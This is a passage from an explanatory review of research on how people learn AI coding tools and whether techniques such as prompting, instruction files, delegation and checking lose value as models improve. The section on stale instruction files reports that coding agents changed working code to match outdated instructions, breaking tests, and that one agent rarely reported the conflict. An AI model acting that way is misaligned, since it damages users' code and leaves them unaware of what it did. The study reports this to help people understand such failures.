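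The engineers consistently felt more productive, but their experience of the work got worse, especially their ability to concentrate without interruption and the mental effort they needed. If practice had been making the tools easier to use, the effort should have fallen. But the tools also changed between the two questionnaires. Cursor made its agent the default in February 2025, and supervising an agent is different work from accepting suggestions. The questionnaires covered only people who were still using AI, so the second one excluded those who had stopped because they found it too tiring.

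### Where the 11-week claim comes from

Companies that sell or measure coding tools often say that developers need 11 weeks to get the full benefit of AI. The number comes from Microsoft's *AI Data Drop* (2024), a blog post about Microsoft 365 Copilot, which helps with office work such as writing documents and summarising meetings. GitHub Copilot, the coding tool, is a different product.

Microsoft surveyed 1,300 Copilot users in many kinds of jobs, all of whom had used the product for at least three weeks. It asked them whether Copilot had improved their work but did not measure how much they produced.

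| What users reported | At 6 weeks | At 10 weeks | After more than 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| Enjoyed work more | 45% | 49% | 57% |
| Better work-life balance | 23% | 27% | 34% |
| Attended fewer meetings | 18% | 22% | 37% |

According to the post, it takes 11 weeks for most people to report improvement in all four areas. But most users already felt more productive at six weeks, and only about a third reported better work-life balance or fewer meetings even after more than ten. The survey also covered only current users, so the percentages could have risen because people who benefited less had stopped using the tool.

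The claim was applied to programming partly through *Dear Diary* (2024), a randomised trial of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft. After three weeks, developers with the tool liked it more and found it more useful, but their coding time and number of pull requests showed no statistically significant change. *Dear Diary* suggests that three weeks may have been too short to become proficient, and cites the 11-week figure as a possible guide. It says the figure came from Microsoft 365 Copilot, but describes it as 11 weeks of using AI for 11 minutes a day, whereas the original post was about saving 11 minutes a day.

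Later versions dropped the warning about the product. In a guide to measuring the impact of its coding tool, GitHub says users can take 11 weeks to get the full benefit of "AI tools". DX's *Findings from Microsoft's 3-week study on Copilot use* refers to about 11 weeks of daily use before developers see measurable gains. LinearB's *Is GitHub Copilot worth it* attributes to Microsoft the claim that developers need about 11 weeks with AI coding tools, and adds that teams often slow down at first. The original survey never measured developers' output.

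## Courses and training in AI-assisted programming

Company records rarely show how many hours a person spent learning a tool. A course has a known starting point and length, so it should give the most direct measure of learning time, provided that someone tests participants' skills at the end. There are few randomised trials of this kind. Two from 2026 measured performance, but in both, students learned to write prompts for a chat model, and neither trial involved coding agents or working developers.

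### Lessons of an hour or less

*Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) tested a 45-minute lesson with 55 engineering students, most of them in their first year and not taking a programming course. The lesson gave students a template for requesting a function, in which they described its inputs, its outputs and the steps between them, and gave an example. It also covered unusual inputs, such as an empty list, and how to revise a prompt that had failed. A comparison group spent 45 minutes learning to work out by hand what Python code does.

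Before and after the lesson, everyone had 15 minutes to solve eight problems with AI. Each problem showed some inputs with their correct outputs, and students had to work out the rule and describe it well enough for the AI to write a working function. The group that learned prompting improved from about 3.7 problems solved to 4.6, while the comparison group stayed at about 3.7. The confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 1.5 problems (p = .056), so the lesson probably helped, but the result could be due to chance. The prompting group had practised on three similar problems during the lesson, so some of its gain may have come from knowing the format of the test.

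The other trial was larger and followed students for six weeks. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026, *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*) taught students in a first programming course to write prompts asking the AI to tutor them without giving away the answer. The researchers randomly assigned students to four versions of the lesson, and 431 students completed every stage. Markers scored each prompt by how many of six recommended parts it contained, such as the student's level and what the AI should not reveal.

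| Version of the lesson | Median time | Score before | Score straight after | Score six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a two-sentence reminder | 1 minute | 24% | 32% | 31% |
| Read comics with example prompts | 3 minutes | 24% | 64% | 39% |
| Chose each part of a prompt from three options | 11 minutes | 24% | 69% | 40% |
| Chose each part, then wrote it and got automatic feedback | 37 minutes | 23% | 74% | 47% |

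Three minutes of reading produced most of the gain that 37 minutes of practice did, at least when students were tested the same day. Students who wrote their own prompts kept more of the gain but still lost about half of it in six weeks. They may have forgotten what they learned, but the later test was also harder. It had a single question on a topic the course had not covered, and students answered it on paper during their final exam.

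The scores measure how closely students followed the recommended method, which may not be the same as learning more. Average marks on the final exam were between 67% and 71% in all four groups, and the differences could be due to chance. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers who asked the AI for explanations scored better than those who handed over the work, but they chose to work that way, so asking for explanations may not have caused the difference. Xiao and colleagues randomly assigned students to lessons in asking for this kind of help and found no clear benefit on the exam. The lessons could still have changed results by a few marks. Every group received some guidance, so the trial can't show how students would have done with none.

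### Why confidence is weak evidence

Courses on coding agents have mostly relied on learners' self-reports. *Agentic Education* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes a course in which Claude Code teaches people to use Claude Code while they build a project. Its ten modules start with setting up the agent and planning a change. Later modules cover saving instructions for the agent, writing hooks (scripts that run automatically when the agent acts), and running several agents in parallel.

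Twenty-seven professional software engineers from one organisation completed the course. Before and after it, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with ten statements about their own ability.

| Experience with Claude Code | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9 | 1.61 | 2.79 |
| Intermediate | 8 | 2.91 | 3.85 |
| Advanced | 10 | 4.23 | 4.69 |
| Everyone | 27 | 2.97 | 3.81 |

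Beginners' self-ratings increased the most, partly because advanced users' ratings had little room to rise. Beginners finished the course rating themselves slightly below where intermediate users had started. Naboulsi did not record how many hours anyone spent, so even accurate ratings would not show how long the learning took.

The ratings may also be inaccurate because the engineers knew that Naboulsi had designed the course, and some may have wanted to be encouraging. Several statements were about whether people understood a feature, and a person can learn what a hook is without getting better at deciding when to use one. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the course from that of using the agent for the same number of hours.

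The prompting trial shows why a comparison group matters. Tran and colleagues also asked students how confident they were about programming with AI. Confidence rose by 35 points out of 100 in the group that learned prompting and by 22 points in the comparison group, which learned to read Python instead. The comparison group's test score improved by only about 1 point. The engineers' average gain of 0.84 is 21% of their scale's range, about the same as the comparison group's rise in confidence. Engineers and students may use such scales differently, but a rise of this size can happen with little improvement in performance.

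Confidence has some value as a measure. In the six-week trial, students whose confidence rose more tended to improve their prompts more, though the correlation was only 0.31.

### Two days at a robotics company

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) reports a small German study that measured professionals' work with an agent on two "focus days", eight weeks apart, at a company that programs industrial robots. Four engineers took part on the first day and three on the second, all with at least seven years' experience of the company's robot software. They did six kinds of task, such as reversing a robot's path or finding errors in its code. On the first day they did three with the agent and three without, and on the second day they swapped which three they did with the agent.

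The training was only a short introduction to the agent at the start of each day. Customers' code had to stay on the company's own server, so Claude Code ran there with GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available model weaker than the best commercial ones.

| | First day, with agent | First day, without | Second day, with agent | Second day, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished in time | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
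| Does the program work? (1 to 5) | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Code quality (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Readability (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The agent did not help overall. By the paper's averages, the gaps in code quality and readability both narrowed from 0.7 to 0.3. The individual ratings match this for readability, but they give a code-quality gap of about 0.6 on the second day, so that gap may hardly have changed. The team leader who rated the work also knew which of it had involved the agent.

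Practice was only one possible reason for any improvement. On the first day, the engineers almost entirely ignored three special commands the researchers had prepared. The researchers then reconfigured the agent to automatically read the programming manual, the task descriptions and a set of rules. Fares and Herbold think the manual helped the agent follow the company's coding standards. An automatic checker found no violations in five of eight solutions made with the agent on the second day, compared with two of ten on the first. Because of the swap, nobody did the same kind of task with the agent twice, so the study can't show how much any one person improved.

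Some habits did change. On the first day, engineers complained about having to type commands in a terminal, but by the end of the second day nobody did. By then, their main difficulty was explaining the task to the agent. But they still asked it to make trivial changes, such as adding a comma, which led to long conversations in which the agent lost track of correct solutions. They had not learned what to delegate from eight weeks of using the agent however they liked. The researchers recommend exercises in deciding when to use the agent, when to edit by hand and when to start a new conversation.

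The engineer who used AI almost daily was the only one to finish a task with the agent on the second day, and the one who rarely or never used AI finished none on either day. Years of robotics experience made no obvious difference. With only four people, this is weak evidence, but the result differs from that of the ETH Zurich study, where frequent users of language models built worse apps.

### The first course rebuilt around AI

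University courses last much longer and teach engineering knowledge as well as how to use the tools. In autumn 2023, the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt its first programming course around GitHub Copilot, which at the time was mainly an autocomplete and chat tool. *CS1-LLM* (Vadaparty, Padala and colleagues, 2024) describes the new course, whose 552 students needed no programming experience and had about five hours of classes a week for ten weeks.

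Students used Copilot from the first week. They spent four weeks learning to read, trace and explain code with variables, loops, functions and lists, and the other six learning to test, debug and divide a large problem into functions small enough for Copilot to write. They applied these skills in three open-ended projects, on data, images and games, which were far larger than first-year students normally attempt.

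The instructors thought students were about as good as earlier classes at reading code and slightly worse at writing it from scratch. Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues (2025) later tested only code reading, in *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes*, by putting seven questions from an older international study in the final exam. Students did about as well as the international averages from before AI tools, and 11% better at explaining in plain English what a loop was for. They may have done better on the loop question because they had practised describing code to Copilot, but the comparison was with students at other universities, who may have differed in many ways.

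Students with previous programming experience scored about 3 points higher on exams than those without, but their project grades did not clearly differ. Vadaparty and colleagues see this as a sign that projects with AI are fairer to beginners. But most project grades were near the maximum, and Copilot could have hidden differences in skill, as the agent did in *(Im)Paired Programming*.

About a quarter of students worried that they relied on Copilot too much. The instructors had told them they could use it for homework if they got stuck, and some used it heavily and then struggled in exams without it. The instructors now recommend that students write small programs on their own before using Copilot. *Prompts First, Finally* (2024) had argued for the opposite order, in which courses start by teaching students to program in natural language. No trial has settled which order works better.

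### Brown's case for teaching specification first

Fisler and colleagues at Brown University want beginners to learn specification and checking because they see an agent as a "flaky compiler". They point out that an agent has to make every choice its user leaves open, so a request is really a specification, and much of the skill lies in limiting what the agent is free to do. They expect that when anyone can produce a program that seems to work, trained people will stand out by being able to vouch for their software, including its security and ease of use.

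This argument would be somewhat weaker if agents became much more reliable, because people would have fewer mistakes to find. But even a perfect agent would have to guess or ask about anything the accountant left out of a request, and the accountant would have to recognise a wrong guess.

Brown tried the idea in spring 2026 with about 20 students who had taken at least one computer-science course. The first assignment was upside-down Tetris, in which pieces rise from the bottom of the screen. According to Brown University's *Brown professors devise course to explore generative AI in computer science education* (2026), an agent could write ordinary Tetris in seconds but made mistakes on the flipped version. Students also had to explain and defend their code in reviews. The instructors ran the course partly to find out what beginners need to know. They suspected that they relied on decades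 of experience without noticing, a problem that Brown University's *Agentic Studio* page calls the "expert blind spot". The course produced journals and opinions but no measured comparison of skill.

A version for complete beginners began in autumn 2026. Students use only chat models for the first two months and agents in the last month. They still write code by hand because, according to Brown University's *Course Design* page, people learn what programs can and can't do by constructing them. The instructor chose not to have a comparison group taught to program only by hand, reasoning that agents are here to stay. The course may therefore show whether beginners can write good specifications, but not whether they learn programming faster or better than they would without AI.

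### What courses have dropped and what remains

These courses have cut less conventional material than their descriptions might suggest. The San Diego course dropped several weeks of Python syntax and put less emphasis on writing code from scratch, but it kept the standard building blocks of programs and practice in reading and tracing code. Students still did 85% of the final exam without Copilot. Brown's beginners spend less time writing code to make room for specification and review, but the university says the course covers the same programming skills as its conventional version.

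Assessment has changed too. At Brown, paper exams make up 55% of the grade and one-to-one code reviews another 15%, while homework and projects count for only 25%. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* describes a class of 96 students who could use AI without limits on coding assignments, as long as they could justify their decisions in an interview.

Neither university has made its first course shorter. Brown University tells beginners to expect 12 to 17 hours of work a week, or roughly 150 to 220 hours over three months. Only a small part of that is practice with agents, and San Diego also spent most of its weeks on programming concepts. The instructors evidently think beginners need far more time to learn engineering than to learn the tools. But their timetables are weak evidence of how long either takes to learn, because universities fit courses to the length of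 a term.

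## Whether techniques for using AI lose their value as models improve

Courses in AI-assisted programming teach people how to word requests, set up an agent, decide what to give it and check what it produces. How long these lessons stay useful depends on what the next model changes.

A technique becomes obsolete when it stops helping, as a settings file does once the tool no longer reads it. A tool absorbs a technique when the tool starts doing the same thing automatically. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem step by step without being told to. Users still get the benefit, but those who learned the technique lose their advantage over those who didn't. A new model can also make skill more valuable by letting skilled users do things that the old model couldn't manage.

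Researchers can look for these effects by giving an old and a new model the same tasks, with and without a technique. Suppose the technique raises the old model's score from 50% to 60%. If it raises the new model's score from 80% to 95%, the technique still helps, and the best achievable score has risen. If the new model scores 80% either way, the technique has lost its value. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether the new model uses the technique on its own or no longer has the weakness it made up for.

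Tool skill has four parts, and the evidence differs for each:

| Part of tool skill | Example | Does it date? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording tricks | Telling the model to think step by step | Yes. Some tricks add little or do harm on newer models |
| Tool configuration | Writing an instruction file for a project | Partly. Formats change and files go out of date, but good instructions can still help |
| Judgement about what to delegate | Knowing which bugs an agent can fix alone | Not tested in people. Different agents mostly find the same tasks hard |
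| Checking results | Comparing a script's output with a finished reconciliation | Tested only indirectly. Running tests still helps, but agents now do much of it |

### Wording tricks

*Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, with techniques that researchers had mostly developed for older models. On 164 short programming problems, GPT-4o solved 90.4% with a plain request and 91.5% when it had to write out its reasoning first, a difference of about two problems. For o1-mini, the scores were 93.9% and 94.1%.

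Some techniques made the newer kind of model perform worse. One has the model describe an expert and then answer as that expert. For summaries of Java code, this raised GPT-4o's average rating from 4.14 to 4.44 out of 5 but lowered o1-mini's from 4.23 to 3.98.

More elaborate techniques still helped with programming. In AgentCoder, copies of the model write code, write tests, run them and fix whatever fails. This raised GPT-4o's score to 96.3%. When Wang and colleagues removed the test results and the repairs, the score fell to 87.8%, lower than with a plain request. The benefit came from running the code, and the careful wording added nothing.

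A prompt can also supply information that the model cannot infer. When GPT-4o was simply asked to translate Python functions into Java, none of its answers passed the tests, largely because it tended to wrap the function in a class that the tests did not accept. A single example of the right format raised its score to 77.6%. A better model would still need information about the format.

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer models from three families, all from 2023 and 2024. Two worked examples raised the number of correct functions by about 10% with GPT-3.5 but only 3% with GPT-4o. With the Qwen models, examples slightly worsened the older model's results and slightly improved the newer one's. Adding wrong explanations for contrast improved both GPT models' results by 8 or 9%. Each test used 195 functions,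 so a 3% gain means two or three more correct functions and could easily be chance. Still, the results give no reason to expect every prompting technique to lose value at the same rate.

The best evidence on a more recent model comes from Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Next Model?* They took 35 techniques from a leading 2026 software-engineering conference, most of which used models such as GPT-4o or smaller ones. They gave the same tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one automatically written prompt, no tools and no second attempt. The prompt clearly beat 13 of the techniques (37%) and beat another nine on some measures, for a total of 22 (63%). The paper concludes that most of the replaceable techniques have a half-life of less than a year.

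That estimate is limited because the study did not run the old techniques on Sonnet 4.6. A technique that lost to the model might still improve it. The tasks also included old public benchmarks that the model may have seen in training, and the techniques were research systems rather than habits of ordinary users.

The same study also made a comparison closer to what users do, testing each prompt with and without the steps of the original method. The version with the steps did best for 12 techniques, the version without them did best for 14, and the rest were mixed. Telling a 2026 model how to reason therefore brought no consistent benefit. The techniques that remained most useful supplied facts about a project or used procedures made for a particular field. An agent with tools could look up some of those facts itself, so these techniques may also become less useful.

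### Why a better model can reward better prompts

If better models made users' skill irrelevant, people would get the full benefit of an upgrade without changing their prompts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested this with images in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote their prompts. Each person had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture, and software measured how closely the results matched the target.

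DALL-E 3 users produced closer matches. To find out why, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts again on DALL-E 3, which let them split the gain into two parts:

Total gain = [Q(new, old prompts) − Q(old, old prompts)] + [Q(new, new prompts) − Q(new, old prompts)]

Q is the average similarity to the target, and the first word in each bracket is the model. The first difference, 0.0084, is the gain from using the better model with unchanged prompts. The second, 0.0079, is the further gain from people writing prompts suited to the better model. About half of the total gain therefore depended on the users.

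Prompts written for DALL-E 3 were 24% longer on average than those written for DALL-E 2, but they brought no clear benefit when used on DALL-E 2. The extra detail helped only when the model could use it, which is consistent with better models raising the limit on what skilled prompting can achieve.

The experiment supports Willison's view that users' skill affects what they get from AI, but it does not support the idea that the skill takes hundreds of hours to learn. People adapted within a session of at most 25 minutes, and nobody moved from one model to the other. Weaker performers also gained more from DALL-E 3 than stronger ones did, so the better model narrowed the gap between them.

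Having GPT-4 rewrite prompts automatically was meant to spare users that work, but it erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning because it had no information that the user was trying to copy a particular picture. An agent that fills in an accountant's reconciliation rules could go wrong in the same way.

Programming may differ from making images, and both image models are now old. Researchers could repeat the test with coding agents by running one group's first requests on a newer model. They couldn't simply rerun whole conversations, because people's later messages respond to what the original agent did.

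### Instruction files

Many developers keep an instruction file in their project, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads before it starts work. The makers of agents recommend this, and more than 60,000 public projects have such a file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the file helps four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests for the task.

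| Who wrote the file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | 300, from popular projects | −0.5% (p = .87) | +20% |
| An agent | 138, from less-known projects | −2% (p = .37) | +23% |
| The project's developers | The same 138 | +2.4% (p = .21) | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, but the developers' files did better than the ones the agents wrote (p = .038). With Claude Code, a developer's file raised the average cost of a task from $1.15 to $1.30.

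The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a Python tool, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the extra cost. But overviews of the project, which many guides recommend, did not help them find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what an agent could not learn elsewhere in the project, such as an unusual convention. A file could also be useful in ways that the tests don't measure, such as by making an agent follow the team's style.

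A smaller test on later models had a similar result. Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3% of runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one. Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded in 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. Each difference amounts to a single run, and with only 17 tasks the study would often have missed even a large effect. When agents failed narrowly, the cause was usually a design or coding mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented.

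One file did save time. It contained a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and with that warning Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished about 24% sooner. That comparison covered only five tasks.

Neither study tested whether the same instruction files had helped earlier models, so these results don't show that the files have become obsolete. The files may never have improved success rates much.

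The evidence is more favourable for skill files, which give an agent instructions for one kind of task. *SkillsBench* (2026) reports that carefully chosen skill files raised success rates by an average of 16.6 percentage points, ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 depending on the model and agent. *SoK* (2026), a review that discusses the same benchmark, reports that files the models wrote for themselves lowered success rates by 1.3 points. The models therefore could not yet be relied on to write these files. Focused guidance helped most, and exhaustive documentation did slight harm.

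### Files that outlive their project or format

Instructions for an AI can become wrong when the project changes, even if the model stays the same. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company code repositories in which developers had never modified 73.8% of their AI configuration files.

They built 40 small projects, each with an instruction file that contradicted the existing code. For example, the file might specify one way of reporting messages when the whole program used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Codex changed working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and after 17 of those runs, the program failed tests it had passed before.

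A one-sentence instruction to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation, and to report the conflict, fixed most of this. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Wording can therefore still matter a great deal with late-2026 models when it tells the agent which of two conflicting sources to trust. Users may not need to write this instruction for long, since Xu and Wu suggest that agent makers build the rule in. The instruction would also be wrong for a team that had just changed its rules but not yet updated its code, so the user still has to know which source is current.

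File formats can become outdated sooner than their contents. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,110 files in the format that the editor Cursor originally used for instructions. The format spread from mid-2024, and Cursor declared it outdated in February 2025. But Cursor continued to read the old files, and developers' changes to them peaked in June 2025.

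In a sample of 65 files, the old format and its replacement covered much the same subjects, such as code quality and project structure. A developer who had learned to write useful instructions would have lost little more than the time it took to move them to the new format. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that general instruction files were the most common way of configuring agents and were still spreading. Developers have kept writing instruction files after one format was replaced, although the popularity of the practice doesn't show that it works.

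### What carries over between tools

AGENTS.md works with several agents, so developers don't have to rewrite the file when they switch. But the same instructions may not help every model. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested 31 public skill files for web development on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1. Adding a relevant file lowered every model's average success rate, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, and made the models process at least 72% more text.

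A file's effect on one model barely predicted its effect on another, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.12. One file about databases raised Sonnet 4's success on a project by 33 points and lowered two other models' by 22 points. The researchers ran each combination only three times, so chance variation probably made the models' results look less similar than they were. Even so, a developer can't assume that a file that helps one model will help its replacement.

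*Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence* (2026) found more carry-over, with one automatically built collection of skills raising the average score of every model tested by 2.3 to 7.4 points. The models used it to review answers they had already written, whereas Yang and Fan put a file into every request. How a tool uses instructions may therefore matter as much as their content. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, 2026) found that when agents decided whether to open a skill file, they got only about half of the improvement in behaviour that a revised file could bring.

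All of these studies tested instruction files, and they show that a particular file may not work as well with another model. A person who has learned to write short, specific instructions and test them could still use that skill with any model. To measure the skill, researchers would need to give experienced and inexperienced users an unfamiliar agent and compare the files they write for it.

### Judgement about what to delegate

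People learn what to delegate to an AI by seeing where it succeeds and fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) calls this knowledge a mental model of the system, and considers how developers could update an AI without contradicting what its users have learned to expect.

After an upgrade, experienced users may misjudge what the new model can do. They may keep doing work by hand that it could do, as Kirby says veterans often do. They may also trust it with something that only the old model did reliably, which is more dangerous because faults can go unnoticed.

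Khatri's results suggest that some of this judgement should carry over. Across 15 tasks that both Claude Code and Codex attempted, their success rates had a correlation of 0.75, so a task that was hard for one was usually hard for the other. But on six of the 15, one agent succeeded only sometimes while the other always succeeded or always failed. On one of these, Claude Code passed in four of nine runs and Codex in none. A user's general sense of which tasks are hard would probably still be useful after switching agents, but it would be less reliable for tasks near the limit of what an agent can do, where judgement matters most.

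This evidence is indirect, because the study compared agents, not people's predictions of their results. Both agents also came from about the same time, and agents from different generations may differ more. The developers in METR's experiments could partly tell which tasks suited AI, but they were judging the tools they had then. A direct test would have veterans and newcomers predict which tasks a newly released model will complete. If veterans predicted no better than newcomers, the judgement they had developed with older models would have lost its value.

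### Checking results

Wang and colleagues found that test results helped when clever wording did not, which suggests that checking code will stay useful longer than clever prompting. A failed test gives even a very capable model information it didn't have. Coding agents already do much of this checking, since they now run tests without being asked.

Somebody still has to make sure the tests are right. In one of the translation techniques in the 2024 study, the model wrote its own tests, and some of them misrepresented the original program. With o1-mini, the technique scored 68.2% on Python-to-Java translation, compared with 80.3% for a prompt with one example. Current models probably write better tests, but they can't test for an accounting rule that nobody has told them about.

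Some checking habits also depend on the agent. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code mentioned the conflict between file and code in 79 of 80 final replies, while Codex mentioned it in two. A user who had learned from Claude Code to look for warnings in the reply would have missed nearly every conflict when using Codex. Running the project's original tests would have exposed most of the damage with either agent.

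Better models could make checking harder to learn, because their mistakes will be rarer and less obvious. An early model might have added up the wrong column, which an accountant would notice in the totals. A later one might match two payments of 500 to the wrong customers, and the totals would still be correct. Catching the second mistake depends more on accounting and engineering knowledge than on familiarity with a model, so practice at catching the first does little to prepare someone for it.

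None of these studies measured whether people who had learned to check one model's work were better than newcomers at checking the next model's. Researchers could give both groups the same programs with known faults, some written by an old model and some by a new one, and count how many faults each group found. If the experienced group's lead was smaller on the new model's programs, part of their checking skill would have lost its value.
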